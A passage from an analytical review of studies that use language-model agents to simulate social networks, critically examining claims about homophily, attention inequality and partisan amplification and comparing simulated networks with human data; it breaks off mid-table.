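The 79% follows from the top posts' share of reposts. If a tenth of the posts receive 90% of the reposts, only about 525 reposts are left for the other 4,270 posts, so at least 3,740 of those must have none.

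The Poisson baseline is a little too kind to the simulation, because it treats all posts as equally old. A post from early in the run has had much longer to collect reposts than one from the end. Suppose that each repost went to a post drawn at random from all those written so far, with no regard to popularity or content. The counts would then follow a geometric distribution, and with mean μ its Gini coefficient is

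$$G = \frac{1}{1+q}, \qquad q=\frac{\mu}{1+\mu}$$

For μ = 1.1 this gives 0.66, so age alone could account for some of the inequality between posts, but 0.94 is far higher. The correction matters less for followers because all 500 agents are on the platform from the start.

The 50 most popular agents average more than 50 followers, and the remaining 450 average fewer than two. Two in five agents follow the most popular one. Larooij and Törnberg see this as preferential attachment, in which those who already have many connections are more likely to gain new ones. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert described this process in 1999.

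### The weak advantage of strong partisans

The claim about partisan amplification is the least well supported of the three. Partisan strength explains only about 1% of the variation in follower counts and 0.7% of the variation in reposts. Larooij and Törnberg call the correlation relatively weak, but they write in their introduction that the model "reliably" reproduces a network in which politically extreme users have disproportionate influence.

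Shuffling the partisan scores tests whether correlations this small could be luck. Randomly reassigning the scores among the 500 agents would give correlations that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√499, or about 0.045. A single run needs a correlation of roughly 0.09, or two standard deviations, to stand out. Four of the five runs reach that level for followers, and three of the five do for reposts. The averages over all runs are more convincing, because the standard deviation of an average of five independent runs is only 0.02.

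That last step depends on the runs being independent. If all five runs used the same 500 personas, the same few agents with appealing biographies could become popular every time. If those agents happened to be strong partisans, the correlation would repeat from run to run, but it would not be evidence about partisans in general.

A few accounts strongly affect the correlation between partisanship and follower count. The figures for the top 10% and the most popular agent imply that follower counts have a standard deviation of at least 17. If the true value is close to 17, an account with 203 followers lies more than ten standard deviations above the mean. Replacing its persona with one two standard deviations less partisan would then lower the correlation by about 0.04, over a third of the average. Run 1, with a correlation of 0.01, may differ from the other runs only in which personas became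 the most popular.

The same large standard deviation also means that a small correlation is not necessarily a trivial effect. An agent one standard deviation more partisan than average would have about two more followers than the average of seven, a difference worth knowing about if it held on a real platform.

The measure also describes users rather than their posts, because partisan strength comes from respondents' survey ratings of the two parties. Larooij and Törnberg nevertheless describe the result as preferential engagement with polarizing content. Strong partisans could just as well have gained followers with nonpolitical posts. Testing their interpretation would require scoring the posts and checking whether the same author's more extreme posts get more reposts.

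### Repeats with other models

Larooij and Törnberg repeated the base simulation with two other language models and report the same qualitative patterns. One was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason before it answers. They call the other llama-3.2-8b, but Meta released no Llama 3.2 of that size, so it was probably the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The patterns are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o-mini.

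Michailidis and colleagues, Törnberg among them, later ran the same platform on four models, including the newer gpt-5.4-mini, with ten runs per setting. They tested a chronological feed and one that favours posts from the opposing party. With full personas, almost no ties crossed party lines. Each agent had only about ten turns, so the segregation forms early. The correlation between partisan strength and reposts was again unstable, and varied widely between runs when they edited only the public biographies.

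Agreement between models can still mislead when they all receive the same prompts. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ferrara (2026) tested several models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an echo chamber simulation. The change with the largest effect on cooperation shifted one leading model's rate by 76 percentage points and another's by only 1. Two models that agree under one wording may therefore disagree under another, and Ferrara concludes that researchers must measure robustness separately for each claim and each model.

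These repeats also gave every model personas that state the agent's party and, in many cases, whom it loves and hates. If such sentences push any language model towards party loyalty, swapping the model will not reveal the problem, but changing the personas would. When Michailidis and colleagues changed the personas, much of the segregation disappeared.

### Does the platform have an algorithm?

Most of the press coverage was about the claim in Larooij and Törnberg's discussion that the patterns arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". *Science* ran a news item titled *Don't blame the algorithms for online polarization* (Richter, 2025). According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Made a Social Media Platform Where Every User Was AI*, the bots sorted themselves into echo chambers even without an algorithm. VICE's *Even Without Bots and Algorithms, Social Media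 Turns Us Into Monsters* said the platform had "No content recommendations."

The base platform does have a simple recommender that favours engagement. Half of every feed consists of posts from strangers, chosen because other agents reposted them a lot. Larooij and Törnberg describe this rule as a proxy for algorithmic amplification, and they define the chronological version of their feed as the one that removes algorithmic recommendations.

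The narrower claim in the paper's results, that the platform has no *complex* recommendation algorithm, is correct. The ranking counts reposts and does not consider the party of the reader or the author. It shows popular posts to Democrats and Republicans alike, so it cannot by itself steer agents towards their own side. When agents follow members of their own party, that choice comes from the language model's response to the persona.

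Turning the ranking off tests its effect directly. The chronological version shows strangers' posts by date, but agents still average 6.9 followers and posts still average 1.1 reposts, so the chance baselines stay the same.

| | Chance | Popularity ranking | Chronological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini, followers | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Gini, reposts | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Followers of the most popular agent | about 16 | 203 | 56 |

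Without popularity ranking, the gap between the measured attention inequality and the inequality expected by chance shrank from 0.62 to 0.30 for followers and from 0.44 to 0.23 for reposts. Popularity ranking therefore accounts for about half of the inequality that chance cannot explain. Segregation did not decrease, and the link between partisanship and attention grew stronger, so neither segregation nor the partisan advantage requires popularity ranking in this simulation.

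The test also casts doubt on how well the simulation matches Twitter. A follower Gini of 0.83 is within the range measured on Twitter, but 0.51 is far below it. The match depends on filling half of the feed by popularity, a proportion that Larooij and Törnberg chose and did not measure on any platform.

Even the chronological version recommends posts, since it shows everyone the newest ones from strangers. The platform needs some rule for showing strangers' posts, because an agent who follows nobody would otherwise have nothing to repost and would never be asked to follow anyone.

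Seemingly minor choices about the feed can also have large effects on these agents. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o-mini and gave agents feeds of 40 posts. Two news posts placed at random in the feed drew 0.23 news-related actions per step. Moving them to the first and third positions raised this to 1.62, about seven times as many. The order of posts could therefore affect which ones become popular, even when nobody thinks of that order as an algorithm.

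The headline in *Science* goes further than this evidence. The simulation shows that segregation can arise without a ranking that takes party into account. But a commercial algorithm learns from each user's past clicks and may recommend accounts that the user's friends follow. Such a system could add to segregation that already exists for other reasons, and the minimal platform has no comparable system to test.

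### Reposting as the builder of the network

Larooij and Törnberg explain their results by a feedback loop between reposting and following. An agent reposts something that fits its persona and may then follow the post's author. The repost also appears in the feeds of the agent's followers, some of whom repost it and may follow the author too. These new followers then see more of that author's posts. Because agents repost in a partisan way, the network grows along partisan lines, and accounts that happen to gain followers early keep gaining more.

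On a real platform, people also find accounts by searching, through friends or because they know someone offline. On the minimal platform, personas find accounts only through reposts, so reposting necessarily builds the network. The loop explains how the network becomes partisan, and one part of this explanation can be checked against the published averages.

Agents agreed to follow the author they were offered in 73.6% of cases, and only about 8% of the resulting ties crossed party lines. So of every 100 authors offered to an agent, about 68 were accepted and belonged to the agent's own party. At least 68 of the 100 therefore came from that party, compared with about 50 if agents had reposted without regard to party. This suggests that much of the sorting happens when agents choose what to repost, before they see any biography. The figures are approximate because the calculation treats independents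 like everyone else, but they are consistent with the finding that hiding the biographies left segregation largely unchanged.

Agents probably repost mostly accounts they do not yet follow. If 73.6% of the roughly 5,250 reposts had led to a new tie, the network would have about 3,860 ties, but it has only about 3,450. Assuming that the network starts empty, the difference probably comes from reposts of authors the agent already followed. These would make up about one repost in ten, although half of the feed comes from followed accounts.

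The other nine in ten went to authors who were new to the agent. The agent may have seen them through popular posts by strangers or through reposts by accounts it followed, and the averages do not distinguish the two. Larooij and Törnberg emphasise the reposts. A log of which half of the feed each repost came from would show how much of the network resulted from the popularity ranking.

None of the six platform changes they tested breaks the link between reposting and following, so the loop between the two is a plausible but untested explanation for segregation. Four of the changes alter the feed, one hides follower and repost counts, and one hides biographies. A direct test would let agents repost as before but have them choose whom to follow from a random list of biographies. If segregation stayed the same, the loop would not be needed to explain it.

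The emotional part of the explanation has less support than the rest. Larooij and Törnberg describe reposting as emotional and reactive, citing research on humans that includes the study by Rathje and colleagues on posts about political opponents, but they did not measure emotion in the simulated posts. A language model that tends to repost whatever matches the politics in its prompt would produce the same network without any outrage.

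They also argue that the loop would have been hard to capture without language models, because it combines network structure with the culture of what people say. Rule-based models challenge this argument, since they produce the same three patterns from a few numbers. Language models would still be needed to study what agents write, but the three results concern only who follows and reposts whom.

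### The limits that Larooij and Törnberg state

Larooij and Törnberg present their findings as a starting point, not definitive conclusions. They describe language-model agents as black boxes that may have built-in biases and that researchers can only partly control. They also say generative simulations are even harder to calibrate to data than conventional agent-based models. The model also doesn't represent whether users enjoy the platform, so a change that improves the network might drive real people away.

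Other researchers have been less cautious about what the results establish. Li and colleagues cite the study as an example of a simulation validated by reproducing known social patterns, although they tested their own work by comparing a simulated effect with a field experiment on people. Reproducing known patterns is a reasonable first test, but it is easier to pass when the modellers know the patterns in advance and check only that the simulation gets their direction right.

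One run with 500 agents took several hours, which made it impractical to vary the settings systematically. Every run had the same number of agents and steps, and every version of the feed showed five posts from followed accounts and five from strangers. It is still unknown how the Gini coefficients or the E–I index would change with two strangers' posts in ten, or with 200 turns per agent instead of 20.

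## Experiments in which language models choose their friends

On a simulated platform, an agent's ties depend on its feed, the posts, the popularity of the people posting and the agent's persona, so it is hard to tell which of these produced a pattern. Several research groups have therefore removed the platform and instead give a language model a persona and a list of people and ask whom it would befriend. Every candidate is equally visible, so a lopsided result must come mainly from how the model responds to the descriptions. The researchers then compare the resulting network with real friendships or with simple rules for how networks grow.

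### Fifty personas and three ways of asking

Chang and colleagues drew 50 personas from US population statistics. Each persona consists only of a gender, an age, a race or ethnicity, a religion and a party. The sample happened to contain 24 Democrats, 26 Republicans and no independents.

Chang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a language model to create friendships among 50 personas. Under the Global method, the model receives all the personas at once and lists every friendship. Under the Local method, it plays one persona at a time and chooses friends from the other 49. The Sequential method works like the Local one but also shows how many friends each candidate has so far. In the Local and Sequential networks, two personas are friends if either picks the other. The researchers generated 30 networks with each method, mostly using GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and shuffled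 the order of the personas each time.

They compared the results with eight real friendship networks of 31 to 70 people, including doctors, prisoners, members of a karate club and workers in a Zambian tailor's shop. The comparison covers six properties:

- density, the share of possible ties that exist
- clustering, how often two friends of the same person are also friends with each other
- the share of people in the largest connected part of the network
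- the average number of steps between two people
- how sharply the network divides into communities
- the spread of friend counts

For each property, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how far apart the generated and real values are:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{generated}}(x) - F_{\text{real}}(x)\right|$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of values that are at most *x*. The distance is 0 if the two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. Chang and colleagues ran the same test on three classical network models, whose settings they fitted to the real networks. The first is a random graph, in which every pair has the same chance of a tie. The second is a small-world model, which starts with neighbours on a ring and adds random shortcuts. The third is Barabási and Albert's preferential attachment model.

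| Method | Average distance *D* | Average gap between means, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, Sequential | 0.330 | 0.332 |
| Language model, Local | 0.361 | 0.220 |
| Small-world model | 0.499 | 0.444 |
| Preferential attachment | 0.569 | 0.807 |
| Random graph | 0.619 | 1.025 |
| Language model, Global | 0.890 | 5.478 |

The Global method did worst although it gave the model the most information. Its networks had far too few ties and often split into disconnected groups. Showing the model friend counts helped reproduce the few very popular people found in real networks. The Gini coefficient of friend counts was 0.35 under Sequential and 0.26 under Local, while random ties at a similar density would give about 0.2.

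The averages somewhat overstate the language model's lead over the classical models. A classical model with fixed settings produces nearly the same density every time, and a single repeated value is always at a distance of at least 0.5 from the eight networks' different densities. Without density, the average distances are 0.32 for Sequential and 0.47 for the small-world model. Most of the remaining gap comes from friend counts, where the distances are 0.19 and 0.62.

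Chang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as their main model because it matched the real networks best out of six. The other five made far too many ties. To reduce the number of ties, the researchers told models how many friends to pick, drawing the numbers at random around an average of five. That amounts to setting a parameter, which language models were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Too much party, too little race and religion

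Cross-party ties were 82% less common than expected by chance under the Local method and 66% less common under the Sequential method, compared with 47% in Twitter data from 2012. Because the personas are split almost evenly between the parties, about 9% of ties crossed party lines under Local and 17% under Sequential. The Twitter figure probably overstates homophily among ordinary users, so the gap between the simulations and real networks is likely larger.

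Dividing the ratio of observed to expected same-party ties by the cross-party ratio gives the strength of the preference, that is, how many times likelier a tie is with any given member of one's own party:

$$\frac{1.851}{0.180} \approx 10 \;\text{(Local)}, \qquad \frac{1.685}{0.340} \approx 5 \;\text{(Sequential)}, \qquad \frac{1.404}{0.528} \approx 2.7 \;\text{(Twitter)}$$

The language model's preference was also two to three times as strong as the one Mosleh and colleagues found among people in a field experiment. That preference was nearly threefold, and the experiment was set up so that party could not affect whom people met.

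Larger models separated the parties more sharply. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 made no cross-party ties, so their networks split into a Democratic half and a Republican half. Real friendship networks nearly always have one connected part that contains almost everyone. Chang and colleagues point out that in a simulated epidemic on such a divided network, an outbreak among Democrats could never reach a Republican.

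The model made the opposite error with race and religion. The table gives cross-group ratios, so lower values mean stronger homophily. Chang and colleagues took the MySpace figures from a study by Mike Thelwall and the survey figures from research on whom Americans confide in. They computed the age figures from average age gaps, so these are less comparable with the rest.

| Trait | Language model, Sequential | MySpace | US General Social Survey, 2004 |
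|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Religion | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Age | 0.90 | – | 0.60 |
| Gender | 0.78 | 1.04 | 0.88 |

Race divides Americans' friendships more than any other trait in the table, but in the model's choices it matters no more than gender. Chang and colleagues suspect that safety training has steered models away from using sensitive traits such as race. Another likely reason is that real people pick friends from segregated neighbourhoods, schools and churches, whereas each persona could choose from the whole list. A simulated society built this way would be divided mainly by party, with only weak versions of the divisions that matter more in daily life.

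### Why the model picks by party

Party correlates with race, religion and gender in the US population, so the political divide could have been a side effect of other preferences. To test this, Chang and colleagues shuffled the traits among the personas, which kept the size of each group but broke the links between traits. Party remained by far the strongest divide. They then showed the model only one trait at a time, and later party together with one other trait. Homophily rose for every trait shown alone but was always highest for party.

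They also had the model give a short reason for each friend it picked, and used GPT-4o to sort the reasons. Party came up in 86.7% of them, religion in 43.0%, age in 21.8%, race in 12.1% and gender in 7.3%. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons need not be the real causes of its choices, but here the reasons agree with the shuffling results.

Telling the model to pay attention to all demographics made no significant difference. Adding interests, which could have given the personas something other than politics to bond over, did not help either. GPT-4o generated the interests from the demographic traits, and many were party stereotypes. In a sample of 1,000 personas, "social justice" was an interest of 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans, while "conservative politics" was an interest of 41.6% of Republicans and no Democrats. When the model was given only the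 interests, political homophily was weaker but still stronger than any other kind. The hobbies that a language model added to Larooij and Törnberg's personas could also have carried partisan cues.

An experiment without politics suggests that part of the overshoot comes from the format. In *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2025) gave 50 personas a random location, hobby and favourite colour and let each choose up to five friends. The models grouped by favourite colour about as strongly as by hobby. Sharing a lucky number had a much weaker effect, though still above chance.

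Papachristou and Yuan compare this with psychology experiments in which people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. A simpler explanation is that a model given three facts about each person has little else to choose by. That would also explain why homophily rose when Chang and colleagues showed fewer traits. It can't explain why political party matters more than four other traits in the same prompt, so the models seem to give party extra weight.

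### Popularity and friends of friends

Attention inequality usually grows through preferential attachment. In the classical version by Barabási and Albert, the probability that a newcomer connects to account *i* is proportional to the number of ties *k* that the account already has:

$$P(i) = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

Language models seem to favor well-connected accounts more strongly than in classical preferential attachment, where the chance of picking an account is proportional to its number of ties. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million tie decisions from four models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. Each newcomer saw up to 50 randomly chosen members with their numbers of ties and picked a few of them. The resulting networks looked more like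 the result of always choosing the most connected accounts on the list. If three accounts had 10, 5 and 5 ties, a newcomer making one choice would pick the first 50% of the time under preferential attachment, but every time under this stricter rule.

The difference grows with the network. Suppose a network grows from four members to 1,500, and each newcomer sees 50 random members and makes three ties. If newcomers always choose the most popular accounts they see, the top account ends up with roughly 220 ties. Under the classical rule, each founding member can expect about 80.

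Papachristou and Yuan found a similar preference for well-connected accounts in all the models they tested. Their networks had 200 accounts, and the models saw who was connected to whom. The preference was weakest in GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 favoured the single most connected account so strongly that the networks became star-shaped.

Papachristou and Yuan also fitted a power law, in which the share of accounts with *d* ties is proportional to *d*<sup>−γ</sup>, and interpreted the slightly larger γ of newer models as a sign of more hubs. In a true power law, a larger γ means fewer hubs, and they interpreted it that way when comparing prompts about school with other prompts. The confusion may come from star-shaped networks, where nearly every account has exactly one tie, which raises the fitted γ even though one account is tied to almost all the others. The direct measurements of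 whom the models chose are therefore better evidence.

Both experiments showed the model how popular each candidate was, in plain figures or lists, with little else to distinguish the candidates. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert added a trait such as age or party, the models weighed popularity against similarity instead of simply picking the most popular accounts. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert didn't correct for the models' preference for some random account names over others, which Giordano De Marzo and colleagues had earlier found to affect how such networks grow. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert argue that this bias hardly matters when a trait is shown, because the models' preference for similar accounts is so strong. It may matter more in the tests with popularity alone.

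People tend to befriend their friends' friends, a pattern called triadic closure that creates the tight clusters in real networks. To test whether language models do the same, Papachristou and Yuan started with two groups of 25 accounts and connected half of the pairs within each group and a tenth of the pairs across groups. They showed each model which friends an account shared with each candidate friend. All models preferred candidates with more shared friends, and most new ties stayed inside a group. The effect was even stronger when the starting network was random, so the original groups did not cause it.

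### Comparisons with human choices

Papachristou and Yuan also used real networks, including Facebook friendships at three US colleges. They removed one of a person's friends, mixed that friend with strangers and asked the model to pick one candidate. They then estimated how strongly each consideration influenced the choice of candidate *j* by person *i*:

$$P_{ij} \propto d_j^{\,\theta_{PA}} \; w_{ij}^{\,\theta_H} \; c_{ij}^{\,\theta_{TC}}$$

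Here *d* is the candidate's number of friends, *w* the similarity between the two people and *c* the number of friends they share. Doubling the similarity multiplies the odds of choosing the candidate by 2 to the power of θ<sub>H</sub>. At Caltech, θ<sub>H</sub> was 0.65 for GPT-3.5 and 1.95 for GPT-4, so doubling the similarity multiplied the odds by about 1.6 and 3.9 respectively. Popularity and shared friends had less effect on both models' choices.

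In a company network, the similarity effect was negative because employees preferred to connect with managers. The models can therefore respond to the setting rather than always favoring similar people.

About 200 people recruited online then made the same kind of choice, each picking one of three candidates in a college or a company based on similarity, number of connections and shared connections. Five language models answered the same questions. The probabilities estimated for humans and models differed by less than 0.10 in most cases and by at most 0.32, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). People and models ranked the three considerations in the same order.

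This is the best evidence that models and people make similar choices, but it is limited. Two random rankings of three items agree one time in six, and the models' choices resemble one another, so agreement from five models is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations. The people also answered a hypothetical question, and similarity appeared only as a number on the form. They did not have to decide whether to befriend a Republican, which is the kind of decision the models get most wrong.

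### Whether newer models overshoot less

The evidence so far suggests that newer models are more biased in choosing friends. In Chang and colleagues' test, all five of the other models showed more political homophily than GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, a preprint by Papachristou and Yuan (2024), states that newer models have stronger biases towards popular accounts, similar people and friends of friends. Its coefficients include exceptions, however. In the Caltech data, the coefficient for similarity was 0.55 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly lower than for GPT-3.5 (0.65) and much lower than for Llama 3 70B (2.43).

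Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured political homophily with the assortativity coefficient, which is 0 for random mixing and 1 for complete segregation. It equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected cross-group ties, if the expected number is computed from how many ties each group has. Their coefficients for party exceeded 0.95, so cross-party ties occurred less than 5% as often as expected by chance. With two equal parties, fewer than 2.5% of all ties would be between parties.

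In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. They generated 192 networks from the same 50 personas, varying the country named in the prompt, the language of the prompt and the prompting method. Party was the strongest divide under three of the four methods, while age was usually the strongest under the fourth, called Global. With GPT-4.1 mini, same-party ties were at least 61% more common than expected by chance under every method, compared with 40% on Twitter. This comparison is rough because the party sizes in the simulated networks differ from those in the Twitter data.

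Prompting in Hindi changed how strongly the personas grouped by religion but hardly affected how strongly they grouped by party. Kilaru and colleagues had only two networks for each combination of settings, so smaller differences are unreliable. They also drew their personas from US population figures even when the prompt was about India or Japan. The experiment therefore shows that the personas' preference for their own party persists when the wording changes, but not how friendships form in those countries.

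The two studies also name their methods differently. Kilaru and colleagues' "sequential" method shows each persona the full list without any network information, as Chang and colleagues' Local method does. Kilaru and colleagues' "local" method shows only a selected group of candidates, so matching the studies by method name would compare different experiments.

Newer models may overshoot because they follow prompts more closely, which would increase segregation if they treat a listed party as an instruction. The older model's better match could then come from following prompts less closely. Suppose a share ε of ties is random and all the others stay within a party. The cross-group ratio is then ε, so a network with 34% random ties would have the same ratio as GPT-3.5 Turbo's Sequential networks. A mild preference for one's own party could produce the same ratio. Repeating the same choice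 many times could distinguish the two explanations, because a random tie would land on a different person each time.

The models in these political tests were released in 2025 or earlier, but the newer gpt-5.4-mini segregated just as sharply when Michailidis and colleagues ran it on the full platform.

### What changes when a network grows through use

In most of these experiments, a tie doesn't affect what anyone sees later, as it would on a real platform. Chang and colleagues' Sequential method includes a little of this feedback, since each persona sees how popular the others have become. But personas choose friends only once, never drop them, and don't post.

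In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let 100 agents form working relationships over time. The agents answered questions or debated together, and each decided how much communication to accept from others. In populations that mixed a stronger and a weaker model from the same family, agents running on the stronger model usually became more influential, but assigned roles could reverse this. In debates, agents arguing for a claim became more influential than their opponents even when the opponents ran on a stronger model.

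However, the experiment partly builds in the rise of prominent agents. A program chooses which type of agent to present as a possible partner, and the probability of choosing type *R* depends on how much communication that type has already received:

$$\pi_R = \frac{D(R) + N(R)\,\delta}{D + N\delta}$$

Here *D*(*R*) is the communication received by type *R*, *N*(*R*) is the number of its agents, *D* and *N* are the totals for both types, and δ is a constant that gives neglected agents a chance of being presented. Suppose each type has 50 agents, type *R* has received 80 of 100 units, and δ is 0.1. The program presents type *R* 77% of the time, although that type makes up half the population. A very large δ would make the two types appear equally often, and comparing that run with a normal one would show how much of the inequality comes from the agents' own choices. The half of Larooij and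 Törnberg's feed that favours widely reposted posts creates a similar feedback.

Experiments with one-off choices also lack features that agents would need to show partisan amplification. Chang and colleagues' personas have a party but no strength of partisanship, and nobody reposts anything. There is also little room for attention to become unequal. In a network of 50 people, nobody can have more than 49 friends, and the highest average Gini coefficient was 0.35, far below the 0.83 for followers on the minimal platform. Papachristou and Yuan's tests on real networks let models add at most 5% new ties, so it is unsurprising that the overall structure hardly changed. These tests could not show what the network would look like if models had made all the ties.

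Homophily is the only pattern that both kinds of experiment measure, and the results differ even for the same model. GPT-4o mini had the strongest homophily of the four models in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's test, with fewer than 2.5% of political ties expected to cross party lines if the parties were equal in size. On Larooij and Törnberg's platform, the same model made about 8% of its ties across party lines. The one-off prompt gave every candidate a party label and no other personal trait. On the platform, agents saw posts first and had to infer the author's politics from them, and some posts may not have revealed any. This may have weakened the agents' preference for their own side, while the feedback between reposting and following may have strengthened it. To separate the two effects, researchers could give the platform's 500 agents a plain list of one another's biographies, let each choose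 seven accounts to follow, and compare that network with the one the platform produces.

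## Simulated and AI-only networks compared with records of human users

The tie-choice experiments compare language models with people mainly through small friendship networks and hypothetical choices. Other researchers run larger simulations and compare the results with records of what people did on Twitter, Facebook or Bluesky. Others study live platforms where every account belongs to an AI agent, to look for patterns seen in human networks.

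Most of this work concerns homophily, and some touches on attention inequality. The closest evidence on partisan amplification is about abusive accounts, rather than strongly partisan ones, on one AI-only platform.

### Agents that argue about politics

In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026) let 1,000 agents discuss a single political issue, either party allegiance, gun control or an abortion ban. Most runs used GPT-3.5, and repeats with GPT-4o, ChatGLM, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 also ended in polarisation. Each agent has an opinion on a five-step scale from left to right and a short reason for it, written by the language model, but no age, job or hobbies.

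At the start, 40% of the agents are neutral and few hold strong views. Each has about four contacts, whose opinions are random. In every round, each agent sees a contact's opinion and reasons and decides whether it would enjoy talking to that contact again. If not, the program gives it a random new partner. The agent then writes a short message to persuade its partner. Finally, every agent reads the messages it has received and states its opinion again.

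Piao and colleagues measure polarisation as the average distance from neutral:

$$s_{pol} = \sum_{k=-2}^{2} |k|\, f_k$$

Here *f*ₖ is the share of agents with opinion *k*, from −2 (left) to 2 (right). The measure is 0 if all agents are neutral and 2 if all are at an extreme. It doesn't depend on which side agents are on, so a population entirely on the far left scores the same as one split evenly between the far left and the far right.

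The share of neutral agents fell to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control. The prompt's wording may have contributed. In the preprint *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the question that agents answer after reading their messages begins by asking whether they have "been persuaded to decide your tendency". On party allegiance, a neutral agent is one without a tendency, so the question nudges it to pick a side.

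In the first version the agents also drifted to the left. Right-leaning agents sometimes changed sides even after talking to someone who agreed with them, but left-leaning agents did not. Piao and colleagues then made each agent check whether its messages and new opinions were consistent, and try again if not. Opinion updates failed this check more than 60% of the time on average. With the checks, the two camps ended up roughly equal. The direction of the drift depended on the model. Without the checks, agents running on Llama 3 drifted to the right.

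### How close the simulated opinions come to human ones

For the comparison with people, Piao and colleagues collected eight distributions of political opinion from Twitter, Facebook, Reddit, political blogs and the ANES. They merged the five steps into left, neutral and right, and report an average difference of 0.21 between the corrected simulations and three Twitter data sets. They consider this small because the eight human distributions differ from one another by 0.45 on average.

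Their table of human data reproduces the 0.45 if one adds up the absolute gaps in the three camps and averages the result over all 28 pairs of data sets:

$$D = |L_1-L_2| + |N_1-N_2| + |R_1-R_2|$$

A difference of 0.21 on this scale means that about one agent in ten would have to change camp for the two distributions to match.

That is closer than the starting distribution, but the eight data sets vary so much that almost any plausible distribution would look close to them. They cover different topics and even describe different kinds of things, since the Facebook data are about shared content and the blog data are about websites. The table shows how well a guess of 45% left, 10% neutral and 45% right would do without any simulation.

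| Human data | Left | Neutral | Right | Difference from the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, politics | 69% | 12% | 19% | 0.52 |
| Twitter, gun control | 56% | 9% | 35% | 0.22 |
| Twitter, abortion | 44% | 11% | 45% | 0.02 |
| ANES 2020, party | 35% | 34% | 32% | 0.47 |

Averaged over the three Twitter data sets, the guess is off by 0.25 and the simulation by 0.21. I chose the guess while looking at the data, but the simulation also needed a correction to balance its camps. A third of the people in the ANES were neutral on party, far more than in any of the Twitter data, so a simulation that matches politically active Twitter users will be more polarised than the general public.

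### Homophily and attention in the same simulation

By the end of the runs, 48.5–88.3% of interactions were within the left or the right camp, roughly three to five times the share at the start. Some of that increase would occur even if agents interacted at random, because the neutral agents disappear. If 40% of agents are neutral and the rest are split evenly between left and right, two random partners are both left or both right 18% of the time. Once no neutral agents remain, the figure is 50%.

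Contact between the camps is a better measure. Piao and colleagues report that 54.8–82.2% of interactions were between like-minded agents and 7.4–10.2% were between opponents. Excluding interactions that involved neutral agents, 8–16% crossed sides. This gives an E–I index of about −0.83 to −0.69, where −1 means no contact across sides. The index for follows in Halberstam and Knight's Twitter data was −0.59 to −0.51. Both the agents and the politically active people in the Twitter data favored their own side, but the agents did so more strongly.

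The comparison is rough because conversations differ from follows, and camps on a single issue differ from party loyalties. The format may explain some of the excess, as in the tie-choice experiments, because an agent knows only its partner's opinion and the reasons for it.

In one comparison, the preprint's simulation comes much closer to the real data. In a study of Facebook by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, the median user received 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources, and 20.6% of users received more than three quarters of it from them. Among the simulated agents, the median was 48.2%, and 29.1% received more than three quarters from like-minded sources. The close match between the medians could be accidental, because Facebook users saw what a ranking algorithm picked from friends, pages and groups, whereas the agents only exchanged arguments about one issue.

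Piao and colleagues also report that popularity among the agents became "scale-free", meaning that a few agents had far more contacts than the rest. The preprint's numbers don't support this. The 20 most popular agents out of 1,000 had 9.38 incoming contacts on average, 2.35 times the mean of about 4. If contacts were random with the same mean, the top 20 would average about 9.6, so attention was no more concentrated at the top than chance would produce. The top 2% of agents had under 5% of contacts, whereas Zhu and Lerman found that the top 1% of Twitter accounts had about 60% of all followers.

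This is probably because agents have no feed or reposts, so a popular agent cannot reach strangers. Piao and colleagues did add influencers who could message everyone, but the influencers' popularity was built into the simulation.

Piao and colleagues are more cautious in the final paper than in the preprint. They removed "human-like" from the title and write that how closely their patterns match human behaviour in size still needs to be validated.

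### Simulations that start from real users

A stricter test gives agents the history of real users and compares the agents' behavior with what those users did next. *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to about 1,000 highly active users in each of three data sets: tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, tweets about the war in Ukraine, and Bluesky posts about the 2024 US election. Ties between users are reposts and similar interactions, not follows.

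At each of 2,000 steps, the program picks a user at random and the language model writes a new post for them, based on their real earlier posts and a small feed. With probability *p*, the model then replaces one of the user's contacts. In the simplest version, it chooses the new contact from five random candidates. Gu and colleagues ran five language models and two simpler methods. One of the simpler methods rewires ties and changes opinions at random. The other is an equation-based model in which opinions are numbers and users swap their most dissimilar contact for the most similar candidate.

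Gu and colleagues compared the final networks with the real ones. Modularity measures how strongly a network divides into communities, and they describe assortativity as the tendency of like-minded users to connect. The table gives the average error on both, so lower is better. The last row for each data set gives the share of stance-changing users whose new stance the simulation got right.

| Data set | Measure | Random | Equations | Five language models |
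|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | Modularity error | 0.116 | 0.064 | 0.026–0.029 |
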